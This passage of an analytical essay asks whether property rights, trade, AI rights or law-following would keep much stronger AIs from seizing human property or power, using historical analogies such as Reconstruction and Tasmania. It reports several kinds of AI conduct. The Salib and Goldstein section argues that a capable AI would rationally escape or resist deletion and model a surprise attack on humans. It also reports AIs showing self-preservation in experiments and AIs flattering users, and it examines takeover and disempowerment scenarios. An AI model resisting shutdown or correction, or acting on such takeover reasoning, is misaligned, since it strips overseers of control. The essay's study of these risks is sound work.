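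Neither example is much like AIs taking property from humans. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so production was bound to suffer, whereas AIs would be taking it from people who produced nothing. In the Alaska example, Filan pointed out that he himself was in much the same position as an Alaskan. An AI that does all the important work would have less reason to expect that what happens to humans will later happen to it.

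Assadi added that wages would give companies a reason to solve the alignment problem, because a company could recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to hand over some of their pay. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to do that could probably train it to do whatever the company wanted, in which case property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs may drift from the goals of the first ones, and humans will then need some other protection.

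### Other arrangements AIs could settle on

Assadi describes secure property for everyone as a focal point, and he accepts that his argument fails if AIs would gain by moving to a different one. He considers three alternatives.

One is that a single superintelligent AI owns everything. It would not need anyone's confidence, so it would have no selfish reason to let humans keep their property. This could happen if an AI improved itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the last.

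Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But he expects that AIs improving themselves this quickly would run short of chips and new data, so he puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent. He also expects AIs' uneven skills to keep humans useful for some time, which would let AIs develop within human institutions. His examples of uneven skills are already out of date. When he wrote, models that excelled at programming contests still struggled to book a flight, but AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

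AIs might also limit property rights to those with a superhuman ability to coordinate. If AIs could make perfectly reliable agreements with each other, they might not need a general rule that protects everyone. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties hide information from each other and cannot bind their future selves, the same obstacles Fearon described between states. AIs might show each other their code, but the neural networks they run on are very hard to interpret. The AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one side could secretly build a weakness into it.

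Assadi adds that large gaps in sophistication don't usually lead to robbery. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his property. This comparison leaves out the state, which is stronger than Amazon and would punish it for theft. There might be no such authority over the most powerful AIs, in which case humans would have to rely on competing AIs to defend their property.

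Finally, AIs could recognize the property rights of all AIs but no humans. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between people never lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology. He sees no obvious reason for AIs to unite against humans when they could form alliances that include both. He thinks they would be more likely to unite if they had no rights, and compares this to slave revolts, such as the one in Haiti, whose leader ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. His reply deals mainly with war, but AIs might not need to fight one if they agreed to stop enforcing human deeds.

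The argument therefore holds only if there are many AIs with different goals and abilities, which develop gradually and coordinate imperfectly. They must also expect to become obsolete, and few of them can hate humans as an end in itself. Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or something comparable would be around 5 to 10 percent even if governments followed his advice. He guessed that it might be twice as high if they did not.

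### Whether useful AIs would exclude the useless

Property rights are useful because they let productive people work together and invest. Expected obsolescence matters because, as Filan repeatedly asked, if humans produce nothing, why wouldn't AIs keep property rights for those who work and end them for everyone else?

Assadi answered that an AI that is useful today will become useless when better models replace it, but will still have its savings. It will then be in the same position as humans are now. Assadi argued that a rule that lets workers rob those who no longer work "is not good for anyone who's planning to retire at some point".

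AIs might instead keep themselves useful through upgrades. Assadi raised this possibility himself and asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to improve, since engineers can examine every part of them and design them to be improved, whereas nobody designed the human brain. He seems right, but his point defeats Assadi's reply only if upgrades can keep an AI competitive indefinitely.

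Some AIs might be so far ahead that they never expect to become obsolete. Filan and Assadi discussed an example in which such AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40 percent, and humans do no work. If the strongest AIs took human property, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages because they expected to be next. Filan replied that the strongest could then seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, an option that no human conqueror has had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. He also expected that simple jobs would always need small, cheap models, so the strongest AIs would just end up building replacements for the weaker ones.

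It is hard to predict whether the owners of valuable computers could guard them against such a threat. But the strike gives the weaker AIs leverage, and humans benefit only if those AIs see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. An obsolete AI could also get the security it wants from a narrower rule that protects the property of every AI, whether or not it still works, but not the property of humans.

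Filan also raised the risk of a chain reaction. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 0.5 percent chance of ever seizing human property, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent, and the others then have less reason to hold back. Assadi called this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs would police each other to protect the system. Having many AIs makes a coordinated seizure harder but increases the chance that at least one of them will attempt a seizure.

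### Hens, mice and pigs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many competing AIs, because one might dominate early, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They also argue that humans would be unsafe even if many AIs did need property law.

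Their reason is that an AI could rob humans without alarming other AIs. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbors. Likewise, AIs could violate humans' property rights and still respect each other's. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to allow this. Humans could not join in because they could not tell a trustworthy AI from one that planned to cheat them.

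Assadi's point about neural networks is a fair reply for current AIs. It is weaker for later AIs that could redesign themselves, especially since they would gain a great deal by being able to prove their honesty. If an AI could prove that it would rob only humans, other AIs would not risk being robbed next, and they would lose this reason to protect human property.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that humans run for the benefit of mice. The mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with different options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, though nobody could say how or when the change would come.

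Under a similar arrangement in human law, a small child can inherit a fortune without understanding it, and a trustee will usually manage it honestly. But the trustee answers to courts run by adults who were once children and often have children of their own. Mice have no comparable protectors, and humans would have them only if enough AIs cared about humans or believed their own security depended on human security.

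People who doubt that AIs would bother to trade with humans sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this argument is mostly wrong, because ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could communicate with them. Assadi uses her point to argue that AIs, which can talk to humans, could include humans in a shared system.

Filan replied that a pig can show that it doesn't want to die, and people eat pigs anyway. By Assadi's reasoning, people who expect stronger beings to arrive should set a better example, but Filan believed that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answered that animals don't respect such a rule among themselves, and that most people have never thought about future AIs. He added that perhaps he should become vegetarian again. This is one informal example, but it concerns people who understand the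 argument unusually well, and most of them apparently don't act on it.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a post about investors who expect their AI shares to buy them planets or galaxies, also argues that AIs could have a property system without us, and that "we wouldn't be parties to their agreements." Even under our own laws, it adds, a far more intelligent AI could get people to sign away what they own. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the post names, replied that a successful AI company might train its AI to follow written rules, including national law, and that current ownership could then carry over because nobody had time to replace it. His defense of property applies only if alignment works, since he wrote that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything".

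AIs could also take human property through taxes. A high land tax would apply to everyone, but an AI that earned a lot from its land could pay it, while a retired human might have to sell. AIs would have little reason to fear losing their own property next, because a general tax is not an attack on property the way robbery is. Assadi's argument is about open expropriation, and it gives much less reason to expect protection from laws that ruin humans without singling them out.

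### The dispute over conquest

Much of the argument about how the strong treat the weak concerns European conquest. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) described how small groups of Europeans defeated the Aztecs and the Incas and captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo used these cases as precedents for how AI might take over, but warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases could not prove anything about AI.

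Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. By one account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. Most of these examples show conquerors leaving people in place because they were useful as rulers or taxpayers, so they are weak evidence about how people who have become useless would be treated.

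Filan pressed Assadi on partial losses, since conquerors have often enslaved people or taken much of their land. Assadi agreed that this can be rational. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan to push Native nations into farming and pressure them to sell most of their land made economic sense, but that Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee did not. Many people in Georgia gained from the removal, which is a reason to doubt his view of Jackson. Even if he is right, Jefferson's plan would have left the Cherokee with perhaps a tenth of their land. AIs could take a similar share of human property without Assadi counting it as total expropriation.

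Tasmania is the hardest case for his argument, and he calls it the most plausible example of rational total expropriation. By his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. When British settlers arrived around 1800, the Tasmanians had no central authority that could make a treaty. The two sides killed each other in scattered fighting, and the colonists moved the few survivors to another island, where most died. Some of their descendants still live in the region.

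Assadi thinks AI will be different because the gap in ability between the colonists and the Tasmanians was enormous from the beginning, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Filan expects the gap between AIs and humans to become that large too. Assadi agrees, but says that by then humans and AIs will have lived under the same property law for a long time. Assadi may also exaggerate how hard it was to negotiate with the Tasmanians. In the early 1830s the colonial government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the remaining Tasmanians to stop fighting and leave. They could negotiate with him, but they had little to offer and no way to enforce his promises.

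So Assadi's answer relies on the shared legal system to protect human property. Sharing a system makes a seizure more disruptive, because loans, contracts and jointly owned companies would tie human and AI property together. But those ties could loosen as AIs did more business with each other, and habit alone might not keep humans inside the system once they became economically irrelevant.

### Keeping property but losing control

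In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that humans would lose control of the economy even if the law held and nobody stole their property. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats seemed ideally placed to stay in charge because they controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which industry needed in huge amounts. Within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role, and in many countries this happened without a revolution.

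In his account, the main reason is that wealth took new forms. Land gave way to factories and railways, and people who started with small loans could build industrial fortunes by reinvesting their profits. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of every new business, but nobody could tell in advance which ones would succeed, and founders who funded their growth from earnings didn't have to sell shares. An ordinary investor still can't buy a stake in every startup. AIs could likewise create kinds of capital that humans don't own and hardly understand.

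Small losses also compound. If the original owners keep 99 percent of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they will have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents capture less than half of the value in an economy, and even at 50 percent they would have only about 3 percent of their original share after five rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Shareholders also usually have little practical control over managers, who know much more about the business. With AIs as managers, humans might lose control long before they lost most of their shares.

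In Millidge's account, humans could live better than ever on a shrinking share of a much larger economy, just as descendants of aristocrats have medicine and travel that a medieval lord could not have bought. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses his comparison to illustrate a peaceful transition in which humans and AIs share power. But the comparison may be too comforting, because aristocrats who lost their rents could take jobs or marry into industrial families, and the new economy still needed people.

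Assadi accepts much of this. He told Filan that AIs would end up controlling most property whatever humans did, because they would earn more and invest their earnings. A smaller human share would make seizure less tempting, by the earlier calculation. But it would also leave humans with less money for lawyers, guards or friendly AIs, so humans would depend more on AIs seeing a threat to human property as a threat to their own.

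### Where AIs would draw the line

AIs that saw human property seized could draw different conclusions. Nearly every AI would have a reason to object if they concluded that owners who no longer work can lose everything, but none would if they concluded only that humans can. Which conclusion they drew would depend on what other boundaries existed and what each AI expected the others to believe.

Assadi has some reason to think the boundary between humans and AIs would be blurred. Companies might have both human and AI owners, people might upgrade their brains or run as software, and AIs might differ from each other as much as the best ones differ from humans. But the difference between a biological human and a computer program is about as clear as a difference can be, and AIs could write it into their law in one sentence. In Weingast's model, an alliance that robs one group and protects another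 can be just as stable as mutual protection, so the need for secure property does not by itself determine whose property is protected.

If property rights depended on ability, the threshold would rise as AI improved, and nearly every AI would eventually fall below it. Assadi's argument works only if AIs would also expect a line between humans and AIs to be unstable, and that line might never move.

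## 2024 to 2026: the argument that trade would keep peace between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs would leave humans alone because trading with humans would be worth more to them than fighting. Assadi relies instead on AIs' fear for their own property. Salib and Goldstein, who first posted the article in 2024, want capable AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious, because their aim is to keep humans safe.

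The proposal applies to misaligned AIs of moderate power, which humans cannot reliably shut down but for which war would still be risky. Humans can control weaker AIs without giving them rights, and rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

### Why both sides would attack

Under present law an AI belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at any time. The company often has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A capable AI can foresee this and has a reason to escape or resist, since deletion or retraining would stop it from pursuing its own goals. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will take the owner's side. The AI therefore has to treat everyone who might help the owner as an enemy, although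 only the company gains from replacing it. Salib and Goldstein expect each side to try to disable the other permanently, because the victim of a partial attack could strike back.

Their table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

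Whatever humans do, the AIs get more by attacking. They get 1,000 rather than 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if humans don't. The same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose.

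The numbers are illustrative. The result depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace, which Salib and Goldstein assume rather than show. They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another, which leaves out alliances between humans and some AIs against other AIs. Grace and Assadi rely on such alliances.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

If the law only stopped people from needlessly deleting an AI or changing its goals, owners could still make it work all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, these protections give an AI that obeys an exploitative owner a payoff of 1,500 instead of 0, while the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. The result is a peace in which humans still exploit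 the AI, but it becomes less safe if humans grow kinder, because an AI that they leave alone can get 5,000 by attacking.

This peace also depends on the exact numbers. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount of protection produces peace. The AIs will obey the law only if it transfers more than 1,000 to them, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans would rather leave the AIs alone and get 3,000, but then the AIs would attack, because 3,999 is more than 3,000.

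AIs would also have little reason to believe the promise. Any improvement in such a right makes humans worse off, so humans would be tempted to take it back. If AIs were growing stronger, Fearon's commitment problem would give humans a further reason to strike early. Because their owners would already control all their work, AIs would have nothing to bargain with except the threat of an attack.

### How small trades could outweigh an attack

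Ordinary commerce has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each gain 3 from an honest exchange, but either could gain 5 by cheating. A court that enforces the contract cuts the cheater's payoff to 2, so both keep their word.

A court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but not one in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to hold the winner to account. Besides the right to make contracts, the AI needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned, and the right to sue, or people could get better terms by threatening to smash its computers. Corporations already have all three rights.

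Humans and AIs can then repeat such trades indefinitely. In each round, they either trade and gain 3 each, or one side attacks and the game ends with the payoffs in the table. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could get from the best attack. Peace is now stable because neither side gains by attacking a partner that intends to keep trading. War is also stable because neither side wants to be the only one that doesn't attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

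They cite some evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence on war between countries is less consistent. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite.

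#### What the repeated game assumes

The game does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but this is true only up to a point. Suppose, as in Fearon's model, that a gain in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same gain now. Even endless trade is then worth only 3 ÷ (1 − δ), so it beats an attack only if

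3 ÷ (1 − δ) > 5,000

which means that δ has to be above 0.9994. If the AIs discount each round by more than 0.06 percent, or think there is more than a 0.06 percent chance that each round will be the last, no number of rounds is enough. How demanding this is depends on the length of a round. If it is a day, AIs can discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade. If it is a year, hardly any human investor would be patient enough.

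The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earnings. The article's appendix works through a three-round version, in which trade earns 4 a round, or 12 in all, and a successful attack earns 10. The players trade to the end because 12 is more than 10. But an AI that traded twice, kept the 8 and then attacked would have 18. Past trade gives it no reason to hold back, so its decision depends on what it expects to gain from humans in the future.

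In Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 interview, Salib acknowledged that the model's assumptions of two players and no discount rate would be "false in the real world" and said it was meant to build intuition. He gave the example of the United States, which could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance but buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because conquest has drawbacks and trade can continue for a long time.

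### Whether AIs would go on wanting human labor

At first AIs would trade with humans because humans own the computers. But that trade would last only until the AIs had bought what they wanted, so lasting peace requires them to keep wanting human labor. Salib and Goldstein think humans may stay better than AIs at some tasks for longer than people expect, especially delicate manual work, but they expect this advantage to run out eventually.

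After that, they rely on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do by spending time on it, even if she is slower. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because she would give up $500 of legal work by doing the return herself.

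Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it never runs out of work it prefers. It can copy itself, so it has enough time, but it may be short of computer chips. Suppose an hour on one chip finds primes worth $100 to the AI (the dollar figures here are illustrative, not theirs). In the same hour, that chip could run robots that service 50 racks of servers, while a human can service only one. The AI therefore gives up $2 worth of primes for each rack it services, and it gains by hiring a human to do it for less. The human is worse than the AI at everything and still gets a job, but the job pays less than $2 an hour.

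In general, the most the AI will pay for an hour of human work is

V ÷ n

where V is the value of an hour on a chip and n is the number of hours of human work that the chip could replace in that time. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes, the limit rises to $20. If it also becomes ten times better at servicing racks, the limit falls back to $2. Salib and Goldstein say that a more capable AI will generally have more to gain from hiring humans. This is true only if AIs improve faster at what they value most than at the work humans do for them.

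Competition among workers could push pay lower still. Two dollars might buy many vaccines in a rich AI economy, but food and housing also take land and energy, which AIs may want for themselves. Filan pointed out that pay could fall below what people need to live, and that explaining a task to a human might take more effort than the human's work was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen, and said that if far more people could do the available work than were needed, "the labor gets bid down to almost zero and everybody dies".

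The article also describes a case in which trade fails completely. If AIs are short of energy instead of chips, keeping humans alive uses up what the AIs need most, and they would do better to take over the world's power supply. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and go back to being short of chips.

#### Trade compared with taking

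Comparative advantage shows that two parties can do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but not that the stronger one does better by trading than by taking. If an AI pays a person $1 for an hour's work that is worth $2 to it, it gains $1. If the land and electricity that keep that person alive would earn the AI $3 an hour, it gains more by taking them, unless the attack costs too much.

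Salib and Goldstein reply that war destroys resources, so even the winner loses something. In one example, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent. Any peaceful division that gives both more than 40 percent is better. But the same calculation offers humans much less protection if AIs are stronger. If AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5 percent, they could expect about 90 percent, and would accept peace only if humans kept less than about a tenth. Salib and Goldstein suggest making an attack more damaging to AIs, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs tried to take over. Humans could live without those chips more easily than AIs could.

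The game also leaves out forced labor. In it, AIs can trade with humans or destroy them, but cannot force humans to work. Alabama's planters needed Black workers and used the criminal law to keep them from quitting, so being useful does not by itself protect a worker's freedom.

### When both sides can see the end of trade

Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee a near date when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably expect a war on that date and so start it now. He therefore thinks it matters a lot that it not be obvious when humans will stop being useful. Filan suggested that humans would then have to study the question without telling the AIs the answer. It seems hopeless to keep that secret from AIs that are better than humans at economics.

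Salib's other answer is more promising. Even a temporary period of trade would give humans time and bring AIs under the law, which could then shape what came later. An AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so courts could fine it for small offenses and still shut it down for the worst ones. AIs might also have to accept limits on the pace of AI progress as a condition of having rights. The article proposes forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. The law might even stop them from getting better at some of the work humans still do best. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, or a right to improve or copy themselves.

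These duties depend on enforcement, just as the freed people's rights did. Humans would have to detect violations by AIs that were becoming richer and more capable, and the fines would have to be large enough to deter them. The plan is strongest in the early years, when humans could probably enforce such duties anyway.

### Whether rights for AIs would speed up the loss of human power

Many people who worry about AI oppose giving it rights. In late 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned that giving AIs rights might prevent humans from shutting down dangerous systems. "Frontier AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings today", he said, as quoted in Landymore's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments of this kind in favor of rights, because they think an AI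 that resists shutdown needs a reason to cooperate.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting AIs personhood would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They object to giving AIs the legal status of companies as well as that of people, and corporate status is close to what Salib and Goldstein propose. An AI that could own property could buy computers, hire people and pay lobbyists, which would give it leverage against humans.

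Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen, but answer that rights would add to the danger only if an AI of moderate power used them to become so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade. Without rights, they say, the same AI would have attacked at once, so at worst, rights only delay the war. But humans would then face a stronger enemy. Salib and Goldstein also assume that war is nearly certain without rights, and Bengio has no reason to accept this if humans can keep such AIs under control or avoid building them. Salib and Goldstein say a ban on building them might be wise but doubt that governments could carry it out.

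Humans would probably also find it hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite against AIs after a failed takeover, and they think rights would not prevent this. That might work after an open attack, but the slow loss of control Millidge describes might never prompt people to unite. If humans can easily withdraw the rights, AIs have less reason to trust them, but if they can't, an early mistake may be permanent.

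The proposal might slow AI development instead. Filan pointed out that a company has little reason to spend money training an AI that it cannot own. Salib suggested that each AI could owe its maker 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times their money. He conceded that this charge would make trade slightly less attractive, and could make war the better option if the two were already close.

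Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, think Bengio's legal worry is mistaken. They argue that US law could require an off-switch even for AIs with a fundamental right to exist, as long as the switch only suspended them and saved their data so they could run again. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a good answer to the fear that courts would forbid a shutdown, but an AI that had used its rights to buy computers in several countries might keep running even if a court allowed one.

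## How far the record after emancipation carries over to humans and AI

Freed people gained legal rights before they had much power to defend them, and for some years the federal government supplied the power they lacked. Humans, by contrast, hold nearly all the power today and would still have their legal rights after losing it, much as India's princes and Zimbabwe's white farmers still had theirs. The Southern record is therefore a better guide to what happens after a group loses power than to what the group can arrange while it still has some.

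| Feature | Freed people | Humans among much stronger AIs | Human position by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Planters needed it | AIs may not need it | Worse, though forced labor becomes less likely |
| Property at the start | Almost none | Nearly everything | Better, though there is more to take |
| Outside enforcer | The federal government, for a few years | None, unless some AIs serve as one | Probably worse |
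| Writing the law | No part in drafting the amendments | Humans write all of it | Better for now |
| Shaping the stronger side | Persuasion only | Companies train the AIs | Much better, if training works |
| Common ground | Species, language, religion | Language | Worse, though AIs need not inherit any hatred |
| Chance of recovery | Migration, Northern votes | Hard to see one | Worse |

The loss of labor's value would probably do the most damage. Black Southerners who couldn't vote could still leave, and some employers and school officials treated them better to keep them. Humans would lose that leverage if no AI wanted to hire them. But planters also used debt and criminal law to hold workers because they needed them, and an AI with no use for human work would have no reason to force anyone to do it. It might still want the land and electricity that people use, in which case the Cherokee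 are the closer comparison, since Georgia wanted their land and had little interest in their labor.

AIs could enforce rights more persistently than the federal government did in the 1870s. Northern voters grew tired of supporting the same intervention before every election, but AIs could watch for violations constantly and cheaply. Humans would still depend on a stronger party being willing to act for them.

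Humans' power to write the law may not protect them for long. Black delegates helped write new Southern constitutions under military rule, but later conventions replaced those constitutions. The most important difference in humans' favor is that they train AIs, whereas freed people could appeal to white Southerners' consciences but could not choose what white Southerners would want. Nobody yet knows how to make AIs reliably care about human rights. If developers could do so, humans might be as safe as the Åland islanders are in Finland, even if, like the islanders, they had no means of enforcing the promises made to them.

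White Southerners shared a language and, for the most part, a Protestant faith with their Black neighbors, but still excluded them. AIs would have less in common with humans, but unlike many Southern Democrats, they would not necessarily want supremacy for its own sake.

Influence lost to AIs could also be harder to recover. Black people in the South regained the vote after millions of others had moved to states where they could vote, but people who lost influence to AIs might have nowhere comparable to go.

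### Who was next in the South

Hanson, Grace and Assadi expect AIs to leave human property alone because seizing it would make other AIs fear for their own. Grace suggested checking how well law protects unpopular minorities. This section applies that test to the South after 1890, but none of the three drew the inference made here.

Naidu found that land gained value where states restricted voting, probably because Black workers had become cheaper to hire. White landowners may also have feared that the attack on Black voters made the law less safe for everyone. Any such fear would have lowered land values, but it was clearly too small to outweigh the gain from cheaper labor. White people's property stayed secure for generations under governments that openly cheated Black voters. AIs might likewise take one right from humans without unsettling the rights AIs themselves rely on.

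Poor white men were right to fear that they would be next to lose the vote, since many of them did lose it. That fear did not stop the new voting restrictions in Alabama, but it helped defeat similar ones in Maryland, where Black men could still vote against them alongside white opponents. White men's fear of losing the vote helped Black voters most where Black men could still vote.

The Fifteenth Amendment is part of the reason some white voters lost the vote. States could not explicitly exclude voters by race, so they used tests of literacy, property and residence, which some white voters also failed. A law against rules that single out humans might have a similar effect. AIs that wanted to exclude humans would need some test of ability or usefulness, and weaker AIs might fail it and object. But Southern legislatures wrote exemptions for white voters and gave registrars discretion in applying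 the tests, and AIs could probably write better exemptions.

The record in the South doesn't fully test whether property rights protect a group without power, because no state seized Black farms wholesale. Georgia did seize Cherokee land, and white titles stayed secure because the Cherokee held theirs under a separate rule. This suggests that the legal form of human wealth would matter. If humans held shares in companies that AIs also owned, those shares would resemble a Black farmer's deed, which white lenders and buyers also relied on. A pension paid only to humans would resemble the payments to India's princes, which the government could end without endangering anyone else.

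### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power, through many small steps as AIs replace people in the economy, culture and government. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it, and all of them can refuse.

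If AIs did this work, a government that neglected its citizens would lose very little. Kulveit and colleagues write that states living mainly on taxes from AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Elections could continue and the constitution stay the same while officials spent less and less on upholding rights. In a version for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses could reinforce each other, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and could become effectively irreversible.

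Some of the Southern evidence supports them. Black men's service in the Union army persuaded many Northerners that freed people had earned rights, and North Carolina's school superintendent defended Black children's schools in 1910 because planters needed their parents' labor. The 1960s fit less well, because Black Southerners regained the vote just as machines were replacing them in the cotton fields. But those workers could find jobs elsewhere, and politicians elsewhere wanted their votes, so we can learn little from their experience about people whom no employer or government needs.

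*Gradual Disempowerment* gives taxes a lot of importance, perhaps too much. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* recalls Mitt Romney's remark, during his 2012 presidential campaign, about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. But the essay agrees that ordinary people have some influence because the system depends on their work, and that this dependence will one day end.

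#### The case that some humans would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies more fully that even if no human earns wages, people will still own capital, which AIs can invest for them. If AIs don't earn wages either, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any pay above that. Humans would then be very unequal, with a few of them still in control.

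The essay also argues that the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would be unlikely to lose power if their AIs were honest and did what they wanted, because there are few enough of these people to make a deal and their AIs would warn them of the danger. It puts the chance that all humans lose power even with alignment solved at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and notes that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

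This is a good reply to the claim that every human would lose power, but it shouldn't reassure most people much. A few owners and officials with AI police would need their fellow citizens even less than Mississippi's planters needed Black voters. Having time to respond also helps less than it seems. Frederick Douglass and Jackson Giles saw what was happening to Black people's rights but lacked the power to stop it. In Fearon's model, too, there may be no year during a slow decline when resisting is the better choice.

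The reply also works best if AIs own nothing. Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants them to earn and keep property, which would give them a growing share of the income that the essay predicts will go to humans. The essay would keep humans as the ultimate owners of any company that AIs run, unless there were strong evidence that the AIs were deeply aligned.

Its author then tries to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and finds it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, people prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths. People who hand more decisions to AIs get ahead of their rivals and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that spend over 99 percent of their output on their own aims. No AI has to plan this, and leaders may not coordinate against it because they no longer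 see it as a loss. The author still considers this scenario unlikely.

One suggestion in the essay fits the historical evidence well. The state would tax AI companies, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the interest. People would have an income that did not depend on the government deciding to pay them every year. In both the South and India, rights that needed repeated action from officials were usually the first to fail.

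Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on an online forum, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad, since few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. His question is about values and does not settle whether the loss would stay peaceful.

### AIs that obey the law

The proposals for AI property rights assume that AIs will respect human rights only when doing so benefits them. In 1897, six years before he rejected Giles's suit, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AIs that treat the law as binding. Such an AI would serve its owner but refuse to break the law for him, even if nobody would find out. The paper calls an AI without this limit a "henchman".

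They worry most about governments. A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. If loyal AIs replaced them, this check would disappear.

They also imagine a prison warden who permanently damages a prisoner's eyesight by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal law that descends from the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, but not an AI warden, because the law covers only a "person". The state itself might also be immune. If AI replaced human officials in this way, one of the few Reconstruction statutes still in regular use could lose much of its force without a repeal or a court ruling.

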